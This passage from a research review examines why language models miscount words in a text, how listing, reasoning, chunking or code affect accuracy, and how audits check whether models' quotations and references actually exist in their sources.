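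The researchers trained a separate probe for each letter and tested each one only on words it had not seen in training, so the probes could not have memorised the counts. They did not control for word length, and longer words tend to contain more of any letter. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was above 90 percent for single tokens in the early layers and above 80 percent at the end of the word. It was always below 80 percent at the position where the model gives its answer, so some of the information is lost before that point.

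The final layers also make the wrong answer more likely relative to the right one. In the same model, the attention heads of the last layer widened the gap in probability between the two answers by about 9 percentage points, and the last MLP added about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of this effect came from the last MLP. These figures are averages over about 100 prompts, and the effect varied widely from prompt to prompt.

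The evidence therefore doesn't support a single explanation for all miscounts. Llama-3.2-3B has a signal that follows the length of a short list, but a late MLP keeps it out of the answer. In long rows the exact count is no longer readable, and with letters some of it is lost before the model answers. Of Dai and Fan's tests, the rows of mixed items are the closest to finding a word in a text. On those rows, a probe recovered the exact count more often than the model stated it in three of the six models. It did not in the other three, so the test gives no sign that they contained a more accurate count than the one they gave.

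## Whether listing, reasoning or code corrects the count

When a chat model answers directly, its layers have to find and count all the occurrences before it writes anything. The task is easier if the model lists the occurrences before giving a total, counts them in one part of the text at a time, or runs a program to count them.

### Records scattered through a long text

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, tested whether thinking mode helps models count in long texts. They inserted records such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86" into essays by the programmer Paul Graham. In each prompt, they described the records before the passage and asked for the count after it. Passages had 1 to 20 records and 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, with 30 passages for each combination of record count and length. They compared direct answers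 with thinking in 12 groups, ten using the same model for both and two using a pair of related models.

With direct answers, the median accuracy across the groups in 1,000-token passages fell from 100 percent for three records to 30 percent for ten and 0 percent for twenty. Thinking raised average accuracy over all counts and lengths by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the group. Even with thinking, accuracy was lower in long passages, as these percentages for passages with five records show:

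| Model | Direct, 1,000 tokens | Thinking, 1,000 tokens | Direct, 20,000 tokens | Thinking, 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 37 | 100 | 33 | 43 |
| Nemotron Nano v2 9B | 40 | 100 | 3 | 33 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47 | 97 | 13 | 73 |
| Ministral 3 8B pair | 73 | 97 | 17 | 70 |

Larger models held up better. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B averaged 98 percent and Gemma 4 31B averaged 99 percent over all passages of up to 20,000 tokens. Adding passages of up to 100,000 tokens lowered these averages to 73 and 88 percent.

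Thinking can make a long task worse. In passages of 100,000 tokens with a single record, Qwen3-32B was right 22 times out of 30 when it answered directly and 14 times out of 30 with thinking. In 12 of the 16 failures with thinking, it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, usually because it kept repeating phrases. These runs did not use a setting that extends the length of text the model can handle. In a separate run with that setting, thinking had higher average accuracy than answering directly at every length.

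### All records at once, or one at a time

To find out why thinking helps, Shan and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B on passages of about 10,000 tokens. When these models answer directly, certain attention heads look back at many records at once from the last position before the number. The researchers call this broad retrieval. To measure how widely a head spreads its attention, they calculated an effective number of records:

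$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j \log p_j\Big)$$

Here $p_j$ is record $j$'s share of the head's attention to the $N$ records. With four records, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 4 if the shares are equal and 1 if a single record has all the attention. For the heads that the researchers selected, $N_{\text{eff}}$ averaged about 80 percent of the number of records.

Broad retrieval combines the information from all the records into one internal state, and higher counts are harder to tell apart from their neighbours. The variation among states, divided by the distance between neighbouring counts, was about eight times as large for the highest counts as for the lowest. Most of this increase came from the states for neighbouring counts being closer together at higher counts, as the theory that attention works as an average would predict.

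In thinking mode, the models usually list the records. Before each new item, some attention heads focus on the next record in the passage, a step the researchers call targeted retrieval. In one Qwen3-8B example, the next record received about 90 percent of the attention that went to records. Once the model has written the item, the text itself shows how far through the records it has got.

The researchers tested both mechanisms by switching off the selected heads. In direct answers, this changed Qwen3-8B's number by an average of 55 percent of the true count, compared with 4 percent for random heads in the same layers. For Gemma, the changes were 25 and 6 percent. In thinking mode, switching off the selected heads made Qwen fail to list the next record in an additional 60 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for random heads. For Gemma, the increases were 80 and 7 percent. The thinking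 test used only ten passages per model.

In another test, using lists without numbers, the researchers copied the internal states from, say, the fourth item over those of the third. Qwen then skipped the fourth record and listed the fifth in 24 of 30 trials, and Gemma did so in 21 of 30. When the researchers copied an item's own states back in, Qwen skipped a record in none of its trials and Gemma in two. The models therefore use these states to decide what to list next. But the states also contain the record itself, so the models may be relying on which city they listed last as much as on how many they have listed.

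In the study, a simple classifier could identify the running count from Qwen's internal states 98 percent of the time in thinking mode, but only 46 percent in direct mode. This comparison needs caution because the 98 percent comes from lists that the researchers chose for being correct, complete and numbered. Across a wider sample of lists, the classifier was right 59 percent of the time for Qwen and 72 percent for Gemma.

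Training on written lists can produce the same contrast in a very small model. The researchers trained two identical four-layer transformers to count characters in shuffled text from Shakespeare. The one trained to write each matching character before the total reached 95 percent accuracy, while the one trained to give the total at once reached 21 percent. They trained each model only once, but size and architecture can't explain the large difference because both models had the same design.

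### How errors accumulate in a long list

A model that fetches records one at a time can fail at each step. If it misses each record with probability $\gamma$, and the misses are independent, the chance of a correct total for $N$ records is

$$P_{\text{list}}(N) = (1-\gamma)^N$$

With a 2 percent chance of missing each record, a list of 20 is complete with probability $0.98^{20}$, or about 67 percent. For direct answers, Shan and colleagues use a different approximation. They treat the model's internal reading as the true count plus random noise that grows in proportion to the count. The answer is right if the reading rounds to $N$:

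$$P_{\text{direct}}(N) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2N\sigma_1}\right) - 1$$

In this formula, $\sigma_1$ is the standard deviation of the noise for a single record, and $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. The table uses $\gamma = 0.02$ and $\sigma_1 = 0.1$, chosen only for illustration:

| Records | Correct with a list (%) | Correct with a direct answer (%) |
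|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94 | 90 |
| 5 | 90 | 68 |
| 10 | 82 | 38 |
| 20 | 67 | 20 |

The researchers fitted both formulas to the median accuracies, adding a small constant failure rate to the first, and predicted results for counts they had left out. The prediction error was about 4 percentage points for thinking and 15 for direct answers, so the first formula describes the effect of the count fairly well. It is less useful for longer texts, because $\gamma$ rises with length in a way that can't be predicted from short texts. Formulas fitted to passages of up to 20,000 tokens were off by at least 44 points for Qwen3-32B on longer ones. $\gamma$ is also estimated from the final answers, so it includes replies that ran out of tokens as well as missed records.

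### A list before the total

Thinking mode isn't necessary for this kind of counting. Shan and colleagues turned it off and told the two models to write each record as a bullet point, in the order of the passage, and then give the number listed. A reply was successful only if it listed every record once, in order, and gave the right total. Across passages with 1 to 10 records, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 297 of 300 and Gemma 4 E4B on 229. When they answered directly, neither model was right for any of the ten test passages with ten records.

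The order matters because the model can use a finished list to work out the total. The researchers showed this by erasing parts of the models' internal states just before the total, while keeping the written list fixed. The table gives the percentage of correct totals:

| Model and kind of list | Nothing erased | Records in the passage erased | List erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 97 | 97 | 1 |
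| Gemma 4 E4B, thinking | 70 | 70 | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B, bullet points | 100 | 91 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, bullet points | 79 | 62 | 30 |

In thinking mode, the models took the total from their own list and no longer needed the records in the passage. With bullet points, they still used the passage a little. If a model gives the number first, it can't base that number on the list, although the number can influence what it lists.

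When a model takes its total from a list, a missing item makes the total too low and a repeated or invented item makes it too high, even though the total matches the list. Two errors can also cancel out, as when a model counting "light" skips "Light" but includes "lightly".

Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025), in *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, give examples of errors in both copying and counting. They showed five models rows of 10 to 100 letters or words, always a multiple of ten, and told them to count carefully with numbers or marks. In one example, GPT-4.1 copied out a row of the letter "u", numbered the letters in its copy and reached 32. The researchers classed the copy as wrong and the counting as right. In another, GPT-4.1 correctly copied a row of 60 words and divided it into six groups, which it marked from 10 to 60. It then said there were seven lines and gave a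 total of 70.

Explicit counting worked much better when the models had to produce a given number of items themselves. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors in their valid replies. QwQ-32B made 57 because it copied items incorrectly from its reasoning into its answer. Producing items doesn't require searching a text, so these results show that the models can keep a written tally but not that they can find every occurrence of a word.

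Research on images gives some idea of which errors to expect in a model's list. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) examined models that count objects in pictures by pointing to each one. They often skipped objects but rarely counted one twice, and whether their totals matched the number of objects they had marked depended on the model. *Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (2026) compared 22 models on long videos. GPT-5 ranked first at listing but third at counting, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked sixth at listing but first at counting. Text is easier to search than video, so the rates may differ, but in both cases a correct total is weak evidence that the list is correct.

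Lists help most when the items differ. For the rows of one repeated symbol that Dai and Fan used, reasoning usually brought no gain.

### Counting in parts

Dividing a row of identical items into short parts partly solves this problem. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, gave models lists of one repeated word, such as "apple", with or without vertical bars that divided the list into parts. The smaller models received parts of 6 to 9 items and the larger ones parts of 15 to 25. The prompt asked either for the total alone or for written steps first. With a divided list, those steps were the count of each part. The table shows the percentage of correct totals:

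| Model | Items | Plain list, total only | Plain list, with steps | Parts, total only | Parts, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11–20 | 38 | 45 | 20 | 95 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11–20 | 80 | 29 | 8 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41–50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41–50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41–50 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24 | 26 | 11 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 20 | 60 | 79 | 91 |

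For most of the models, only combining parts with written steps worked well. Written steps alone hardly helped GPT-4o and made Llama much worse on short lists. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved a great deal with either change alone. It may have used hidden reasoning even when it displayed only a total.

Inside Qwen2.5 7B, the count restarts at each bar and rises until the end of the part. The model then writes down the part's count and later adds up the counts. To test the addition, Hasani and colleagues swapped internal states between two lists. In their example, one list has parts of 7, 4 and 8 items, totalling 19, and the other has parts of 5, 6 and 3, totalling 14. Swapping the states for the second part should change the totals to 21 and 12. Across many such pairs, the swap moved the model's answers towards the new totals.

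The remaining errors accumulate across the parts. A list of 91 to 100 items has about five parts of 15 to 25. If the errors are independent and the addition is always right, GPT-4o's 86 percent would correspond to about 97 percent accuracy on each part. On the same assumptions, Qwen2.5 7B's 24 percent for 41 to 50 items corresponds to about 79 percent on each of six parts. Qwen2.5 7B's average distance from the true count did fall, from 10.5 items to 2.2.

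The experiment leaves out much of what makes words in a text hard to count. The researchers inserted the bars themselves and had to know in advance how many items each model could count reliably. Every item was the same word, so the models never had to decide what to count. Prose is already divided into sentences and paragraphs, and a user can ask for a count in each, but Hasani and colleagues did not test this. A user who instead cuts the text at fixed lengths has to avoid splitting a word between two parts or including the same sentence in both.

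### Counting with a program

If the model can run code, it can leave both the search and the addition to a program. For a text of any practical length, the program won't lose count or pick a round number. But it counts exactly what the code specifies, which may differ from what the user meant. Here are four ways to count "light" in the constructed passage with Python, where `text` holds the passage:

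| Code | Result | Places counted |
|---|---|---|
| `text.count("light")` | 3 | includes "lightly", leaves out "Light" |
| `text.lower().count("light")` | 4 | includes "lightly" |
| `text.split().count("light")` | 2 | leaves out "Light" |
| `len(re.findall(r"\blight\b", text, re.I))` | 3 | the three intended places |

The first version gives the expected number for the wrong reason. The third would also miss "light" followed by a comma in another text, because it leaves punctuation attached to the word. A model can avoid these mistakes by stating its counting rule and having the program print each match with the words around it.

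Hou and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked GPT-5 thirty times for a program that counts "how many letters or words" a string contains. Only 11 of the programs worked for both kinds of string. The others required the user to specify whether to count letters or words. Ten of the 11 gave perfect results, and one was right half the time. The request was ambiguous, so the low number reflects unclear rules more than GPT-5's ability to write code.

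The program also needs the right text. Code can usually open an uploaded file directly, but if the user has pasted the passage into the chat, the model may have to retype it inside the code, and any sentence it drops or changes makes the result wrong. Copying was a weak point in the WhatCounts test with Python, and Dai and Fan saw models drop or add items when copying long rows. Finally, the model has to run the program and report its output. Yehudai and colleagues saw a model without tools write a program and make up the result.

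### Whether a model uses code without being asked

A chat model with access to code may still answer without running any. The closest evidence comes from arithmetic. In *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI models that could choose when to run code. GPT-4o multiplied small numbers correctly in text and used code for very large ones. It made its errors on numbers in between, which it often multiplied in text although they were too large for it to do so reliably. The smaller GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code at smaller numbers and got every multiplication right. Counting a word in a short passage looks easy, so a model might skip the code there too, but the study did not test word counts.

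Newer research also finds that models use tools at the wrong times. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems, ten times each, without a calculator. They classed a problem as needing the calculator if the model got it wrong at least once, a strict definition that includes problems the model got right nine times out of ten. When the calculator was available, Qwen3-8B failed to use it on 24 percent of the problems that needed it, Qwen3-4B on 70 percent, and two Llama models on about three quarters. Qwen3-8B also used the calculator for 45 percent of the problems it could solve reliably without it.

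*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite tendency in six Qwen and Llama models. Without special instructions, these models used tools too often, even for easy tasks. When the prompt described tools as expensive, they also stopped using them for some hard tasks and lost accuracy. When asked to reason about whether it needed a tool, Llama 3.1 8B often wrote that it would use one but never issued a valid request, and its accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent.

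The two studies used different tasks, tools and prompts, which may explain why one Llama model underused tools in the first and overused them in the second. In both, probes could often read from a model's internal states whether it needed the tool, even when the model made the wrong choice. Larger models have similar difficulties. According to *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), GPT-5.5 made tool calls it didn't need and skipped ones it needed.

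None of these studies measured how often a commercial chat service runs code when a user pastes in a text and asks how many times a word occurs. That rate may also depend on the service's hidden instructions and on whether code is available in a given conversation. Asking directly for code is more reliable. When Chen and colleagues added the instruction "Use code to answer the following question", the models they tested always wrote code. In harder puzzles, that code sometimes only spelled out the model's guesses without searching for a solution. In one of their examples, GPT-4o counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly when asked to use code.

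## Checks of whether quotations exist in the source

Researchers have run verbatim checks, which automatically search the source for each quoted string, on answers about medical guidelines and summaries of interviews. Others have done the same by hand. None of them asked how often a word occurs, but their results show how often models quote correctly when the source is in the input, and how much that rate depends on the instruction and on what the check accepts as a match.

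### Quoting from medical guidelines

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models 222 clinical questions and relevant sections of four guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Another model had written the questions from these guidelines, so the guidelines contained the answers. The models had to reply in two or three sentences and, after each claim, name a section and quote a short passage from it word for word.

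Software then searched the named section for each passage. It accepted three kinds of match:

- **Exact:** every character is the same.
- **Normalised:** the passage matches once the software ignores capitals, extra spaces, styles of dash and quotation mark, and the guideline's own reference numbers, bullets and table markup.
- **Elided:** the passage contains an ellipsis, and the pieces around it appear in the section in the same order. The software ignores pieces shorter than ten characters and requires at least two longer ones.

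In the constructed passage about Marta, "upstairs, a second light came on" would be a normalised match because its first letter is lowercase. "Light from a street lamp … across the steps" would be an elided match. The elided rule doesn't limit how much text a quotation may skip, so "Marta knocked lightly … the door opened" would pass, although in the passage she waits while two lights come on.

The table shows the percentage of quotations that passed for six of the models:

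| Model | Quotations | Exact | Normalised | Elided | All matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 682 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,065 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 960 | 94.3 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 97.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 713 | 61.7 | 15.4 | 1.7 | 78.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 783 | 44.8 | 23.9 | 0.3 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 450 | 55.8 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 66.2 |

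For each of the eight models left out of the table, at least 94 percent of quotations passed the check. When given the text and clearly instructed to copy from it, most current models quote almost perfectly.

The matching rule has little effect on these models' scores but a large effect on Claude Haiku 4.5's, which would be 45 percent if only exact matches counted. A failed match also doesn't prove that the model invented the passage. The model may have changed one word, or copied a real sentence but named the wrong section, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

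### From a genuine quotation to a supported claim

A genuine quotation can still be poor evidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore followed each claim through several stages:

1. Software splits the answer into sentences, and a model picks out those that make a clinical claim.
2. The claim needs a quotation of its own. A quotation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
3. At least one of the claim's quotations has to pass the verbatim check.
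4. A judge model reads the question, the claim and the quotations that passed, and decides whether they support all of the claim, part of it or none.

These are the percentages of all claims that remained after each stage:

| Model | Claims | Has a quotation | Quotation is genuine | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
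| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 631 | 66.1 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 |

Claude Opus 5 never misquoted, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent of its claims. The other claims usually contained a detail that the quotation lacked. In one answer, the model advised low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quoted passage recommends the aspirin but doesn't mention when to start. Less often, the model turned a cautious recommendation into a firm one or extended it to more patients.

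Most of these details were in the source, but Opus 5 had quoted too little of it to support them. When the researchers had a model search the supplied sections for the missing evidence, it found a genuine passage for 316 of the 345 Opus 5 claims it looked up. Adding these passages would raise the share of supported claims from 37.1 to 85.1 percent.

Opus 5 also writes long sentences, which are harder to support with a short quotation, but length explains only part of the gap. Among claims under 25 words with a genuine quotation, the quotation fully supported 59 percent of Opus 5's claims and 81 percent of GPT-5.4's.

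The exact percentages depend on the judge. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases by hand, and one agreed with the judge model on 91 percent of them and the other on 89 percent. Another judge model, Grok 4.3, accepted 30 percent of the claims by Opus 5 that had a genuine quotation, while the main judge accepted 38 percent. Support is much easier to judge for a question about the word "light", because it depends only on whether the quoted sentence contains the word.

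### How the small models failed

The examples in the study's appendix show that the three weakest models often failed to follow the citation format, which is a different fault from inventing text. GLM-4.7-Flash answered a question about blood pressure and kidney disease with a target value and no quotation. Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the same target with a quotation but added a sentence about the strength of the evidence that had no quotation. GPT-4.1 mini wrote a whole paragraph of advice and put five quotations at the end.

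The researchers counted quotations at the end only toward the last claim. If each quotation could cover up to five claims before it, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's claims with a genuine quotation would rise from 36 to 63 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5's figures are distorted for a different reason. It often included the quoted evidence in the answer, so little was left after the software removed the citation markers, and only 345 of its 792 sentences counted as claims.

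Format can't explain all the failures, because 31 percent of Haiku's quotations and 34 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's also failed the text search. Small models can do this task well, though. 99 percent of GPT-5 mini's quotations passed, and it had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78 percent.

### What the instruction and the matching rule change

A much lower figure for GPT-5.4 comes from Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*. They tested whether models could turn interviews with parents into education plans for children with special needs. For each concern, the model also had to supply a quotation from the parent. The researchers removed spaces, standardised the form of the characters and searched the transcript for each quotation:

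| Model | Quotations found | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 of 40 | 95.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34 of 36 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 32 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 of 32 | 40.6 |
| Breeze-7B, without further training | 7 of 28 | 25.0 |
| Breeze-7B, with further training | 17 of 21 | 81.0 |

The sample was only ten synthetic transcripts. With 32 quotations for GPT-5.4, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, or more if errors cluster in particular interviews.

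Punctuation accounts for some of the failures. When Chen and Ou ignored it, the match rate rose to 59.4 percent for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The wording of 13 of GPT-5.4's 32 quotations still differed from the source. The transcripts imitate speech, with fillers and self-corrections, so the model may have tidied up the parent's words when quoting them.

The prompt allowed this because it called for concerns in the parent's own words but did not require the quotation to be an exact copy. In the clinical test, which did require exact copies, GPT-5.4 passed 97.4 percent of the time, or 94.3 percent counting only exact matches. The instruction is the most obvious difference between the two tests, but they also differ in language and kind of text, so it may not explain the whole gap in results. A more generous matching rule closes only a small part of that gap.

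Training can teach the same convention. The score of Breeze-7B, a small model for Traditional Chinese, rose from 25 to 81 percent after training on 582 examples, with the prompt unchanged. Teachers had annotated 25 transcripts using only exact quotations, and 15 of those transcripts went into the training data.

Zhang and colleagues changed only one instruction in the prompt. Instead of asking for "a SHORT verbatim passage", they asked for a passage that supports every point of the claim. Quotations became about a quarter longer. For Claude Opus 5, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1 to 54.0 percent, though some of that rise may be due to chance, since two more runs with the old prompt had given about 43 percent. Most models quoted as accurately as before. For GPT-4.1 mini, however, the share of claims with a genuine quotation fell from 36 to 21 percent, so asking a weak model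 for fuller evidence may produce fewer genuine quotations.

### Quotations in interview research

Social scientists who analyse interviews support each theme with quotations from participants. In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) tested whether Microsoft's Copilot could do this. In September 2024 they uploaded five published datasets, some more than 150 pages long. For each dataset, they used a single prompt to request a complete analysis of no more than 800 words, with four to eight themes and quotations for each theme.

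The researchers searched the data for each full quotation, then for any three consecutive words from it and for key words. They called a quotation modified if some words had changed but the message had not. A failed text search was not enough to call a quotation fabricated; they also had to find no similar sentence. On average across the five datasets, 36.0 percent of Copilot's quotations were correct, 6.5 percent modified and 57.5 percent fabricated. One passage of the article gives the share of fabricated quotations as 44.5 percent, but that number is the standard deviation.

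Copilot's accuracy varied sharply between datasets, which the average does not show. The published means correspond to 58 quotations in total, of which 22 were correct. All 14 quotations from one dataset were correct, but only 8 of the 44 from the other four were. Copilot also took most of its quotations from the first two or three pages.

Human researchers also misquote. Jowsey and colleagues checked the published analyses of the same data and could not find 14.8 percent of their quotations in it. That figure probably overstates how often the researchers misquoted, because one team had published only 15 of its 54 interviews and the missing quotations may come from the rest. But another team had published its full data, and one of its quotations included advice about cleaning used masks that is not in the transcript.

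De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, objected that the test had set Copilot an impossible task. For one of the datasets, interviews about parenting with traits of borderline personality disorder, Copilot had produced eight quotations, seven fabricated and one modified. De Paoli repeated the analysis of this dataset with GPT-4o, giving it one interview at a time and asking only for labels with a matching quotation. De Paoli traced all 21 quotations in a sample to the interviews.

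Four of the 21 quotations left out words without marking the gap. In the source of one, a practitioner complains that there is never any childcare, goes on to school holidays, calls this "a basic", and ends with "we need to be able to provide". GPT-4o's version reads "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide". De Paoli compares this to the way researchers tighten quotations for publication. The quotation would fail a strict text search, and it would also fail the elided rule from the clinical test because it has no ellipsis. GPT-4o's accuracy is 100 percent if unmarked omissions are allowed and 81 percent if they are not.

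The repeat shows that a model can avoid inventing quotations on this material, but it doesn't show what prevented the invention, because De Paoli changed the model, the prompt and the amount of text at once. Even if a model fabricated one quotation in ten, a sample of 21 would contain none about 11 percent of the time.

### Five classes of quotation error

The errors in these audits, and those in legal documents, fall into five classes. A text search catches only some of them, as these examples from the passage about Marta show:

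| Error | Example | Result of a text search |
|---|---|---|
| Altered wording | "Upstairs, another light came on." | no match |
| Joined fragments | "Marta knocked lightly and the door opened." | no match |
| Real text from the wrong place | "Upstairs, a second light came on", given as the opening sentence | match, unless the search covers only the stated place |
| Real text that does not support the claim | "Marta knocked lightly and waited", given as a place where the whole word "light" occurs | match |
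| Wholly invented text | "The light went out again almost at once." | no match |

If enough words change, an altered quotation is indistinguishable from an invented one. For example, Copilot presented a quotation that called healthcare workforce immigration "an existential issue, especially for Scotland". Jowsey and colleagues suspected that Copilot had merged several statements from the data, but they could not find which ones, so they classed the quotation as fabricated.

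Lawyers deal with all five classes, because a court filing must quote earlier decisions correctly and give the page. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) collects examples from real cases. In a Colorado lawsuit, a plaintiff attributed a sentence on the power of courts "to police themselves" to a Supreme Court decision that does not contain it. In Pennsylvania, a lawyer cited a real decision for a rule about defamation that the decision does not discuss.

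To find out whether AI can detect such errors, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. For a misquotation they replaced one or two words with synonyms, so that a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions". They added 300 descriptions of court rulings that language models had written, most of them wrong. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search legal databases, found these shares of three kinds of error:

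| Error | Found by GPT-5 (percent) |
|---|---|
| Misquotation | 95.2 |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2 |
| Wrong page number | 52.8 |

Changed wording was the easiest of the three kinds of error to detect, even though the meaning stayed the same. The agent often couldn't access the information it needed to check page numbers. It also raised many false alarms. Its overall scores imply that only about 41 percent of the citations it flagged were among the known errors, although some of the rest may have been real mistakes by the lawyers. If the source text is available, an ordinary text search takes less computation and catches misquotations even when a word has been replaced with a synonym.

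### When the text does not contain what the user asks for

In the clinical test, a suitable passage almost always existed. But if a user believes that "light" occurs five times in the passage about Marta and asks for all five sentences, two of them don't exist. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) measured how models respond to similar requests, though for facts rather than quotations.

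Roig generated documents from a database, so that every fact in them was known, and included questions about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents. Other questions asked for details that a particular document leaves out. Any specific answer to such a question is an invention. The study covered 35 open-weight models and processed 172 billion tokens. The table shows the percentage of these questions to which selected models invented an answer, at the most favourable temperature for each:

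| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.5 | 30.6 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0 | 32.2 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5 | 56.7 | not tested |

Given 32,000 tokens of documents, the median model invented answers to about a quarter of the questions. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested invented answers to at least 10 percent. A model's family predicted this rate better than its size did, and within the Llama 3.1 family, the 70-billion-parameter model invented answers more often than the 8-billion-parameter model.

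Finding facts and declining to invent them turned out to be separate abilities. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered about 90 percent of the questions about a fact in a single document, but it invented answers to about half of the questions that had no answer. A high score for quoting real passages is therefore weak evidence of what a model does when there are none left to quote. Controlled experiments could test why models invent support in that situation.

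Lowering the temperature does not reliably reduce fabrication. Roig found that a temperature of zero gave the least fabrication in only 47 percent of the combinations of model, length and hardware.

### References and quotations from memory

Large audits of what models produce from memory have tested references, which are simpler to verify than quotations because a database can confirm whether a paper exists. The two tasks are related, but a model may reproduce a famous line correctly and still fail to name an obscure paper's authors, so error rates for references can't be used as error rates for quotations.

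For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from published papers and removed one reference from each. They asked 26 models to supply the missing reference without searching the web, and collected 24,518 replies. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no paper in any of four large indexes.

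By this measure, 55.4 percent of the replies were fabricated. The rate ranged from 10.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4 percent for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it declined to answer 52.1 percent of the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3 percent were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always answered, and 13.0 percent of its replies were fabricated.

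Among models from the same developer, the smallest one tested named real papers with a working identifier least often. Alibaba's Qwen3 did so 0.9 percent of the time with 8 billion parameters and 12.9 percent of the time with 235 billion. Meta's Llama 4 Scout did so 2.2 percent of the time, compared with 36.5 percent for the larger Llama 4 Maverick.

When the models cited real papers, they nearly always gave the right year and journal, but almost half of these references had the wrong author list, typically a genuine first author followed by invented co-authors. Some replies combined a real paper's title with the identifier of an unrelated one, such as a study of fat tissue with the number of an article on orthodontics. Fifty of the 69 passages had contained a fabricated reference when published, but Topaz and colleagues found that the models rarely repeated it and usually invented a different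 one.

Newer models have not always cited legal cases more accurately. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 percent of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but was 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. A citation counted as false only if the case did not exist or its name and number belonged to different cases. The study did not check the wording of quotations, so the documents may contain further errors.

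Such documents do reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Like the tracker of newsroom mistakes, this one leaves out error-free documents, and many of its cases concern invented decisions, not invented wording. Texas has proposed a rule that would require anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and descriptions of rulings are not fabricated.

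## Experiments on why models invent support for an answer

In the constructed example, the model answers "five" and then supports that number with two sentences that the passage does not contain. No large study appears to have followed this whole sequence, from a model's own wrong word count to invented quotations. Researchers have tested parts of it on other tasks, such as flight routes, grammar correction and academic references. Their results bear on four explanations, more than one of which can be true:

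| Explanation | How the invented sentences arise | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The number is already in the input when the list begins, and the model writes a list that fits it. | A higher stated number leads to more invented sentences. |
| Separate processes | The model computes the number in one way and produces the support in another. | The number and the list can be wrong independently of each other. |
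| Copying errors | The model starts to copy a sentence and drifts into other likely words. | Invented sentences resemble genuine ones and occur even when the number is right. |
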